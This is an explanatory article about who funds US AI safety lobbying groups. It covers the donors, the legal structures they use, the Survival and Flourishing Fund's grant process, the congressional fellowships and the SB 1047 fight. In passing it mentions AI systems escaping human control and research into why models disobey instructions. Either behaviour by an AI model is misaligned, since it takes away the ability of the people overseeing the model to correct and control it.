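# Who funds the US AI safety lobbying groups, and the criticism of that funding

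## The donors, the groups and the legal routes between them

A handful of US nonprofits lobby Congress and state legislatures, especially California's, for rules on advanced artificial intelligence. These AI safety groups argue that the most capable systems could do severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and that the companies building them will not restrain themselves enough unless the law requires it. Much of the groups' money comes from very few people: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype; and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

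Several of these donors, and many of the people they fund, have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its main causes. Critics have argued since 2023 that the money gives a narrow circle too much influence over AI policy. The amount depends heavily on what one counts, because the same donors also fund technical research, fellowships, malaria vaccine trials and campaigns for farm animals. They spend far more on this other work than they are known to spend on lobbying.

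### The groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) focuses mainly on Congress and the federal government. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its declared supporters include Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a grantmaker whose main funders are Moskovitz and Tuna.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity. Open Philanthropy funded the charity, which registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, as Matsakis reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023). Tallinn has given to both the charity and its lobbying arm.

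Encode and Secure AI Project do much of their work on state law. Encode began as a student campaign and now lobbies in Sacramento and Washington, with money from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Secure AI Project, which Tallinn also funds, promotes state bills that would require AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, is best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It lobbies and makes grants, funded largely by one very large gift from Buterin. PauseAI US wants a halt to frontier development, which is more than the other groups ask for, and relies on volunteers, protests and public fundraising. Tallinn's fund did not list PauseAI US among its 2025 grantees.

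### What the law lets each kind of body do

US tax and election laws treat charities, advocacy groups and political committees very differently. Most of the argument over "dark money" (political spending whose original donors stay hidden) stems from these differences.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Allowed within limits | May not support or oppose candidates | Annual tax return; donors' names generally stay private, except at private foundations |
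| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited | Some, so long as it is not the group's main activity | Annual tax return, including grants it makes; donors' names generally stay private |
| PAC | Not its purpose | Gives limited sums to candidates, out of limited gifts | Names of donors who give more than $200 a year |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Raises and spends without limit, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them | Names of donors who give more than $200 a year |

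A charity that chooses the tax code's spending formula may spend up to a fifth of a small budget on lobbying, and never more than $1 million a year. Private foundations, which very rich donors usually use, owe a penalty tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying. A donor who wants to pay for lobbying on a large scale therefore needs a 501(c)(4), and gives up the tax deduction. Moskovitz and Tuna have one, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and both sit on its board, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* page.

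One organisation can use several of these forms at once. ARI is a 501(c)(4), has a sister charity, and has registered a political committee, ARI PAC, with the Federal Election Commission. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the election filing names only that group, not its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, an AI safety group active in the 2026 elections, for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs in this way.

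Most of what outsiders know about nonprofits comes from Form 990, the annual return that nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service. Nonprofits with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version, and those with revenue below $50,000 need only confirm that they still exist. A group that files the full form has to name the organisations that received its larger grants, but it does not have to tell the public who its donors are. Finding out who funds a lobbying group therefore means searching the returns of its possible funders, which works only if the funder is an organisation that files. A rich individual can give directly to a 501(c)(4) without leaving a public record.

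The returns also come out slowly. The Action Fund's treasurer signed its 2024 return on 16 November 2025, when some of the spending in it was almost two years old. Reports under the federal lobbying law come out every quarter and show what a group spent and which bills it worked on, but again not its ordinary donors.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna are the largest donors in the field by a wide margin. They give mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess projects. When the organisation took that name on 18 November 2025, it also wanted to advise other wealthy donors, and it turned its programmes into funds that outsiders could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Money from donors other than Good Ventures is growing, but it made up only a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in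 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By September 2026 the organisation had directed a total of $7 billion since 2011 and was on track to give $2 billion that year, Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

Those sums cover every cause. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI up to October 2023 at more than $330 million. The organisation now commits more than that in a year. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

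These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field), so they are not a lobbying budget. The largest AI safety grant in the organisation's history, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research body led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. The same update mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington, Caleb Watney, but gives no total for policy or lobbying.

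An outside count is somewhat higher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, added up 226 grants in Coefficient Giving's public database and got about $400 million for 2025. The two counts define "AI safety" differently, and the digest's compilers describe many of their own numbers as best guesses, so the $50 million difference is not a measure of spending on policy work.

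Donors also fund policy work that is not legally lobbying. Open Philanthropy's grants paid for research at think tanks and for the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which Politico covered in 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Critics can fairly call this influence, but it should be counted separately from the wages of registered lobbyists.

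The best public evidence on funding for lobbying is the Action Fund's tax return. Siviq's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, on a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, shows that the fund spent $58.6 million in 2024 and gave $16.7 million of it to US organisations. The largest US grant, $6.4 million, went to Accountable Justice Action Fund, and the second largest, $2.95 million, went to ARI. The fund made a few other grants with an evident AI purpose, none above $400,000, and together with ARI's they come to roughly $3.8 million. That total overstates the fund's spending on AI lobbying, because some of it paid for research and training. But charities that received money from Good Ventures may also have done some lobbying within the legal limits, which the Action Fund's return would not show.

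The fund also reported $1.2 million of political spending for 2024. It works on housing, farm animals and criminal justice as well as AI, so the total alone does not show that any of the money went to election spending on AI issues.

### Tallinn and the S-process

Tallinn gives much less, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Unusually, the fund has no endowment; it organises rounds of evaluation, and Tallinn then pays for the resulting grants. The rounds have grown from $2 million in 2019 to about $35 million in 2025. The totals in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results add up to about $146 million over seven years, a small part of it from co-funders.

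Tallinn openly wants restrictions on AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities for applicants include liability laws, data centre certification, speed limits on development and off-switches, along with more constructive aims such as AI for healthcare. Like Moskovitz, he was an early investor in Anthropic, a fact that critics later stressed.

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works like this.

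An organisation applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a form, which also enters it for a "speculation grant". This is a quick, smaller payment that trusted individuals, chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, can approve before the main evaluation. Approval guarantees the applicant a place in the funding round. The fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant, so these individuals largely decide which applications are evaluated, although an evaluator can occasionally let one in directly.

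The evaluators, called "recommenders", then read the applications. Each recommender draws up a marginal value function for every applicant, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. This value normally falls as funding grows, because the first $100,000 may keep a group running, while the fifth $100,000 may go to something less important, such as a nicer office. Recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them during the round.

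An algorithm then allocates the money. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described it, the recommenders take turns, and on each turn the algorithm gives a slice of one recommender's budget to the group that person's function ranks highest at that point. If a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, the second $100,000 for A at 4, and the first $100,000 for group B at 6, the money goes first to A, then to B, then to A again. If another recommender has already covered A's first $100,000, the money goes to B first. A group can therefore receive a lot of money if one recommender rates it highly, even if the others are lukewarm.

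Tallinn uses his own judgement at two stages, the first less visible than the second. Like the recommenders, he draws up functions, but in his he rates how valuable it is to let each recommender direct the next dollar. These ratings determine how much of the budget each recommender steers. In 2025 he could then make final adjustments to the amounts. SFF's results remain recommendations until he pays, and some may fall through if a grant proves too awkward to complete.

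The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in its 2025 round. Six worked in the main track, three in a track on fairness and three in a track on freedom, which looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating power. SFF had expected the freedom recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they directed $13.99 million of the $34.33 million total, presumably because Tallinn chose to defer to them more heavily. That included $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 grant. Two of the three freedom recommenders, the AI ethicist Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, let SFF publish their names, and the third stayed anonymous.

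Besides Encode, the lobbying groups in that round were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with $772,000, and Secure AI Project, with $383,000. Secure AI Project had already received a speculation grant of $520,000, more than its eventual recommendation. The three recommendations add up to $1.67 million, just under 5 per cent of the round. Including the AI Policy Institute, which publishes opinion polls and told Semafor in 2023 that it planned to start formal lobbying, brings the share to nearly 10 per cent. Most of the rest went to research, forecasting, training and journalism. Some of it had little to do with AI, including $1.5 million for a project to screen orders of synthetic DNA.

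SFF offered $9.7 million of the 2025 total as matching pledges, which a group can collect only by raising funds elsewhere. One stated aim is to make grantees less dependent on a single source, which is a fair response to a common complaint about this field. However, none of the three lobbying groups' grants were matching pledges.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so its 2026 total will reflect AI spending even less accurately than the earlier totals.

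### Buterin and Omidyar

Buterin's support for the Future of Life Institute consists mainly of one gift. In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, Politico reported in March 2024. That is more than four times the total of SFF's rounds from 2019 to 2025. The gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke token whose creators had sent Buterin a huge quantity without being asked. Its dollar value was only on paper, because trying to sell that much of a thinly traded coin drives down the price.

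The gift allowed the institute to plan around its own reserves and fund others, whereas groups such as ARI and Encode must persuade somebody to renew a grant every year or two. In the second half of 2023, the institute joined Tallinn as a co-funder of an SFF round.

ARI names Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, as a supporter on its website but publishes no amount. Omidyar Network matters to the dispute mainly because it did not grow out of effective altruism, so its support counts against the idea that ARI draws on a single circle of donors, though how strongly depends on how much it gave.

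### One grant, from donor to lobbyist

ARI is the best example of how much the public record reveals about funding. In October 2023, when ARI was starting out, Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was funding it entirely himself. He had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, so the connection to the movement predates the grants. ARI took in about $500,000 in 2023 and spent only $23,000 of it. The next year its revenue was $5.24 million, according to its tax return as reproduced by Siviq.

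Most of that increase has a known source. Open Philanthropy published a grant of $3 million over two years, titled *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Action Fund's return for 2024 lists the matching payment of $2,948,728, also for general support. The difference of about $51,000 is probably because accountants record money promised for a later year at slightly less than its face value. If ARI booked the whole grant in 2024, as its accounting method would normally require, a single donor supplied about 56 per cent of the year's contributions. ARI ended the year with $3.1 million in promised grants still to come and only $30,427 in net assets free of donor restrictions, a small reserve for an organisation that spent $2.6 million.

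Some of the money then went to lobbyists, which is legal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) paid Navigators Global $240,000 and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid $227,500 for lobbying. It classed $1.36 million, a little over half of its spending, as advocacy and lobbying, and the rest went to policy research, communications and running the office. In a quarterly report to Congress filed in October 2024, ARI declared $230,000 in lobbying expenses (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Outsiders cannot trace a particular Open Philanthropy dollar to a particular meeting on Capitol Hill, because general support grants are pooled with a group's other money.

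The only contribution the Action Fund received for 2024 was a gift of listed shares worth $79.3 million, and its public return does not identify the donor. It is a safe inference that the gift came from Moskovitz and Tuna, because they sit on the fund's board and their fortune came from technology shares.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) now voluntarily names its main supporters. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and a few individuals, including both founders and their wives. ARI says that it takes no money from for-profit companies or from outside the United States, and that its donors have no part in running it. This is more than a 501(c)(4) is legally required to disclose, but without amounts, readers cannot tell whether Coefficient Giving still supplies more than half of the budget.

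ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is even less transparent. It raised $4.6 million in 2024, reported no lobbying, and gave $935,000 to the Aspen Institute, a think tank. Siviq's copy of its tax return includes a calculation that the tax authorities use to test whether a charity has broad public support. By that calculation, about $3.4 million, roughly three-quarters of the year's contributions, came from large private donors, counting only what each gave above roughly $93,000. The charity had to give the Internal Revenue Service those donors' names, but the public copy replaces every name, address and amount with "RESTRICTED".

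## 2023 and 2024: reporting on congressional fellows, think tanks and California's AI bill

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of the later criticism repeats or builds on it. Bordelon focused on the fellows and think tanks that Open Philanthropy was funding while the Senate worked out how to regulate AI, and wrote less about registered lobbyists.

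### The fellows and the think tanks

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that finds people with expertise in AI or biotechnology and helps them into one- or two-year posts in government or at think tanks. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon funds the fellows whom hosts want, and that most received a base salary of $105,000.

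Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license advanced AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees.

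It is harder to establish how much these people influenced any bill. Young's office told Bordelon that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI, while Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. But Open Philanthropy had advertised "drafting legislation" as part of the job. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

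The think tanks received far more money than the fellowship. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of its funding. RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the US government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing.

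Bordelon also traced ties to the two AI companies that critics thought would benefit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023.

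Holden Karnofsky had the closest personal connections to AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, according to Fortune (2025).

### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests or draft bills that might benefit a funder. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He suspected that paying people through Horizon was a way to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

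Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not direct fellows to particular offices and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organisation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. He also denied that financial gain motivated anyone involved.

The answer on screening is slightly oversimplified. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests that Open Philanthropy hoped to bring people who shared its concerns into government, though it falls short of a test of belief.

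Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other groups do the same thing, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the science association. Horizon therefore looks less unusual than it did in October, although Stretton's rule would exclude the company-funded fellows as well.

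The case for a financial conflict is weaker than the case for a policy conflict. Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant that bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic, but pledged to put all returns back into philanthropy.

In 2025, consistent with his pledge, Moskovitz transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the New York Times expected his early investment to be worth billions, as quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Moskovitz has given up the personal profit, but he still has an interest in Anthropic's value because a rise means more money for the causes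 he supports, including AI policy.

### Extinction and present harms

Two of the main critics in Bordelon's reporting thought the network was directing Congress to the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted lawmakers to address bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and feared that focusing on speculative dangers would produce unsuitable laws. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, called the fear of catastrophe science fiction and asked what evidence there was for it. Both had a stake in the argument, since they wanted the same lawmakers to adopt a different agenda. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

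Venkatasubramanian's most specific argument was that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly and may get one chance to legislate before moving on. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at once. That is true, but it doesn't address the limits on legislators' attention.

Congress passed no law about extinction, though one would expect such a law if fears of extinction had used up its one chance to regulate AI. Lawmakers and lobbyists said a corporate campaign was why no bill to regulate AI had moved forward, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Congress might have passed a privacy or anti-discrimination law if it had heard less about catastrophe, but the companies would have had reasons to resist that too.

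Not all Horizon fellows worked on catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some were studying how to audit AI tools for equity, and that one had helped run the government's programme of free home Covid tests. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many people in AI policy who did not particularly share its worries.

Raji's complaint about unequal resources is harder to dismiss. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. She thought this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than the network around Open Philanthropy.

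### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench the leading ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

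There were grounds for suspicion. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at Omidyar Network and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked them to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal was not yet final.

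Levine thought Raji had the economics backwards. He wrote to Bordelon that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, and so help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems need not be covered. Anthropic was not pushing for licences either. Its co-founder Jack Clark had written in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners".

Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on which companies the rules cover. Take an invented example in which complying costs $5 million in staff, tests and paperwork. That is 0.5 per cent of the budget for a company spending $1 billion on a model, and 10 per cent for one spending $50 million. If the rules cover both companies, Raji is right, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of the smaller budget. If they cover only models costing at least $100 million, the smaller company pays nothing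 and Levine is right, at least until that company wants to build a model that reaches the threshold. Complying would then add 5 per cent to the model's cost, which is unwelcome but unlikely to stop a company that has just raised $100 million.

However, besides the cost of compliance, a company that needs a licence faces the risk that the regulator will refuse it or take a year to decide. A company with experienced lawyers and a model already on sale can wait more easily than a newcomer. The threshold may also cover more companies over time, because if the law defines it by computing power alone, cheaper chips will bring smaller developers within its scope. Levine's argument therefore works well for safety reports and tests that apply only to the most expensive models, but much less well for requiring permission to build, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.

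A licensing law could have protected OpenAI regardless of Open Philanthropy's motives, even if Levine was right that nobody was seeking a profit.

### RAND, the White House and Senator Cruz

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's October executive order on AI. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Politico, Alstott and colleagues had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in drafting the order, which is compatible with Politico's account of what his staff did.

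In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four federal agencies about staff who had joined them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend people to the government and keep paying them. He pointed out in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* that agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. This gap in disclosure is a more useful point than his headline claim about "Big Tech", since Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 and the money was his and Tuna's, not the company's.

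Cruz's letter to Matheny that September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) has similar problems. He observed that the executive order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to Congress, which supports Politico's account. But he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, when it had given money to OpenAI and its main donor had invested in Anthropic. He also wrote that Matheny was on Anthropic's trust, although VentureBeat reported that Matheny had left it at the end of 2023. The letter was partisan, and much of it was about alleged censorship of conservatives.

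The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, later obtained documents on one such staff loan. While working in the Biden White House, Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic supported such limits in 2025. Georgetown had paid Buchanan's salary and the government had reimbursed the university, so in this case taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

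### Philanthropists and corporate lobbyists

Bordelon's last major piece of 2023 was about the cultural friction between young effective altruists, who had arrived in Washington with a strong sense of mission, and some established policy people who resented them. One biosecurity researcher called the spread of money from funders linked to the movement "an epic infiltration", a phrase that VentureBeat repeated. The researcher was anonymous, so readers could not tell whether the judgement was disinterested or came from irritation at competing for the same grants.

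By May 2024 Politico was describing a different balance of power. IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, to persuade Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. The campaign seemed to be working. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing the wrong path. Even Young, one of the senators with a Horizon fellow, thought the government's existing steps were broadly appropriate. That the network had lost the argument by spring suggests that Politico's October headline, which said it had taken over Washington, overstated its influence.

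Some effective altruists complained that Politico treated corporate lobbying as ordinary business and philanthropy as something sinister. They had a point about the tone of the coverage and the scale of corporate lobbying. Writing about the October investigation in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) noted that five technology giants spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. According to Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, corporations and their trade groups employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023.

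But Bordelon did write about the corporate money, both in the May article and in his report on the Google and Microsoft fellowships. There is also a reasonable case for scrutinizing fellows more closely than lobbyists. A senator who meets a Meta lobbyist knows whose interests the lobbyist represents, but may not know who pays someone on their own staff, and outsiders are even less likely to know.

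### What later filings show about Horizon

When Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources and that it refused donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

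Tax filings now partly show who funds the Horizon Institute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of funders' returns, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 organisations between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this in a single grant, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $100,000. Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations therefore account for about 40 per cent of the total.

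Almost all the rest, $17.7 million, came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at large charities such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. A donor recommends the grants, but the charity's name goes on the tax return, so nobody can tell from the returns who chose to support Horizon. It could have been dozens of unconnected donors, or Moskovitz and Tuna again. The remaining funders gave about $455,000 in total, or 1.5 per cent, including $25,000 from the Amado Foundation.

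Cause IQ, which also republishes tax data, lists Horizon's total revenue for 2023 as $4.35 million, far less than the grant Good Ventures reported for that year. Horizon may instead have counted the grant in the year Good Ventures promised it, but the two sets of figures are not enough to confirm this.

Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation or the apocalyptic arguments for it. This supports Zwetsloot's claim that Horizon does not enforce a particular view, though a donor who mainly wants Congress to take AI seriously could be happy with fellows in both parties.

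### Sacramento: SB 1047 and Gray Swan

The largest legislative fight of 2024 was in California. In February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year, but they would not have needed a licence. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's failures led to catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

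In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that propose or promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. Tallinn has funded the first two. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety itself $5.2 million in late 2022. Critics who described the bill as a project of effective altruism's donors were therefore largely right about two of its three sponsors.

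The third, Economic Security California Action, does not fit so well. It belongs to a family of groups that campaign for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped to start the national organisation, but that organisation did not grow out of effective altruism or the fear of rogue AI.

The sharpest personal accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In July 2024 Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for testing the safety and security of AI models. If SB 1047 forced developers to prove their models were safe, they might become Gray Swan's customers, and Hendrycks would profit from a bill his own organisation was sponsoring. Pirate Wires had its own ties to the technology industry through its founder, Mike Solana, who also worked for Founders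 Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest because he held equity in a company whose market the bill could enlarge. There is no good evidence that he supported the bill for that reason, and he had been warning about AI catastrophe long before Gray Swan existed. Within days he announced that he would give up his shares and stay on as an unpaid adviser, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were as pure. Divesting removed his stake in the company's future profits, but it would have been more convincing if he had done it before a journalist wrote about the conflict.

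OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although the capture argument implies that leading developers should want safety rules because the rules protect them. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, responded most favourably of the four. It asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Critics could reasonably point to this, but it is hard to believe that the bill was a plan to entrench the incumbents when most of them fought it. Their opposition is weaker evidence about licensing, which the bill left out.

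Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders also fought SB 1047, arguing that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The firm had invested in such developers, so its interest was at least as direct as Hendrycks's. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

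## 2025 and 2026: the charge that donors manufactured fear of AI

Until 2025, most criticism of the donors was about their access to officials, particularly who paid the Senate's fellows and who sponsored California's bill. Then a broader accusation spread in Washington that the same few donors had paid to make the public afraid of AI.

### Weiss-Blatt's map and Sacks's billion dollars

The charge relies heavily on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she explained how she added up grants for work on existential risk from AI, meaning extinction or something comparably bad. She used the grants that effective altruist funders publish on their websites and two public databases of such grants. The total from 2014 to 2023 was half a billion dollars, mostly from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts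 from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the charitable fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange. She left out money for work on bias, privacy or jobs. Her separate map of the recipients includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs.

By November 2025 she had put the total at more than $1 billion. That is believable, since Open Philanthropy's own figures for 2024 and 2025 would add $519 million to the earlier half-billion. Her claim that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds is less believable. It may have been true of one year's donations, but it can't be true of the institute's total funding, which includes Buterin's 2021 gift.

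David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, based an accusation on Weiss-Blatt's total. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money". But Weiss-Blatt's total included technical research, such as grants to labs that study why models disobey instructions, as well as advocacy.

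For much of the period the movement was also trying to keep its views on AI quiet. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* collected old forum posts in which prominent effective altruists advised one another to talk to outsiders about global poverty instead. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Weiss-Blatt meant this evidence as proof of deceit, and people who joined the movement to fight malaria have some reason to feel misled. But it also weakens Sacks's charge, because the movement was not using its fears to scare the public while it was hiding them.

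Sacks's other evidence was a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. His figures match an Ipsos survey in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. In that survey, Canadians (40 per cent) and the Dutch (36 per cent) were about as doubtful as Americans. American optimism had risen by four points since 2022, so if donors were funding a propaganda campaign in those years, it was not succeeding.

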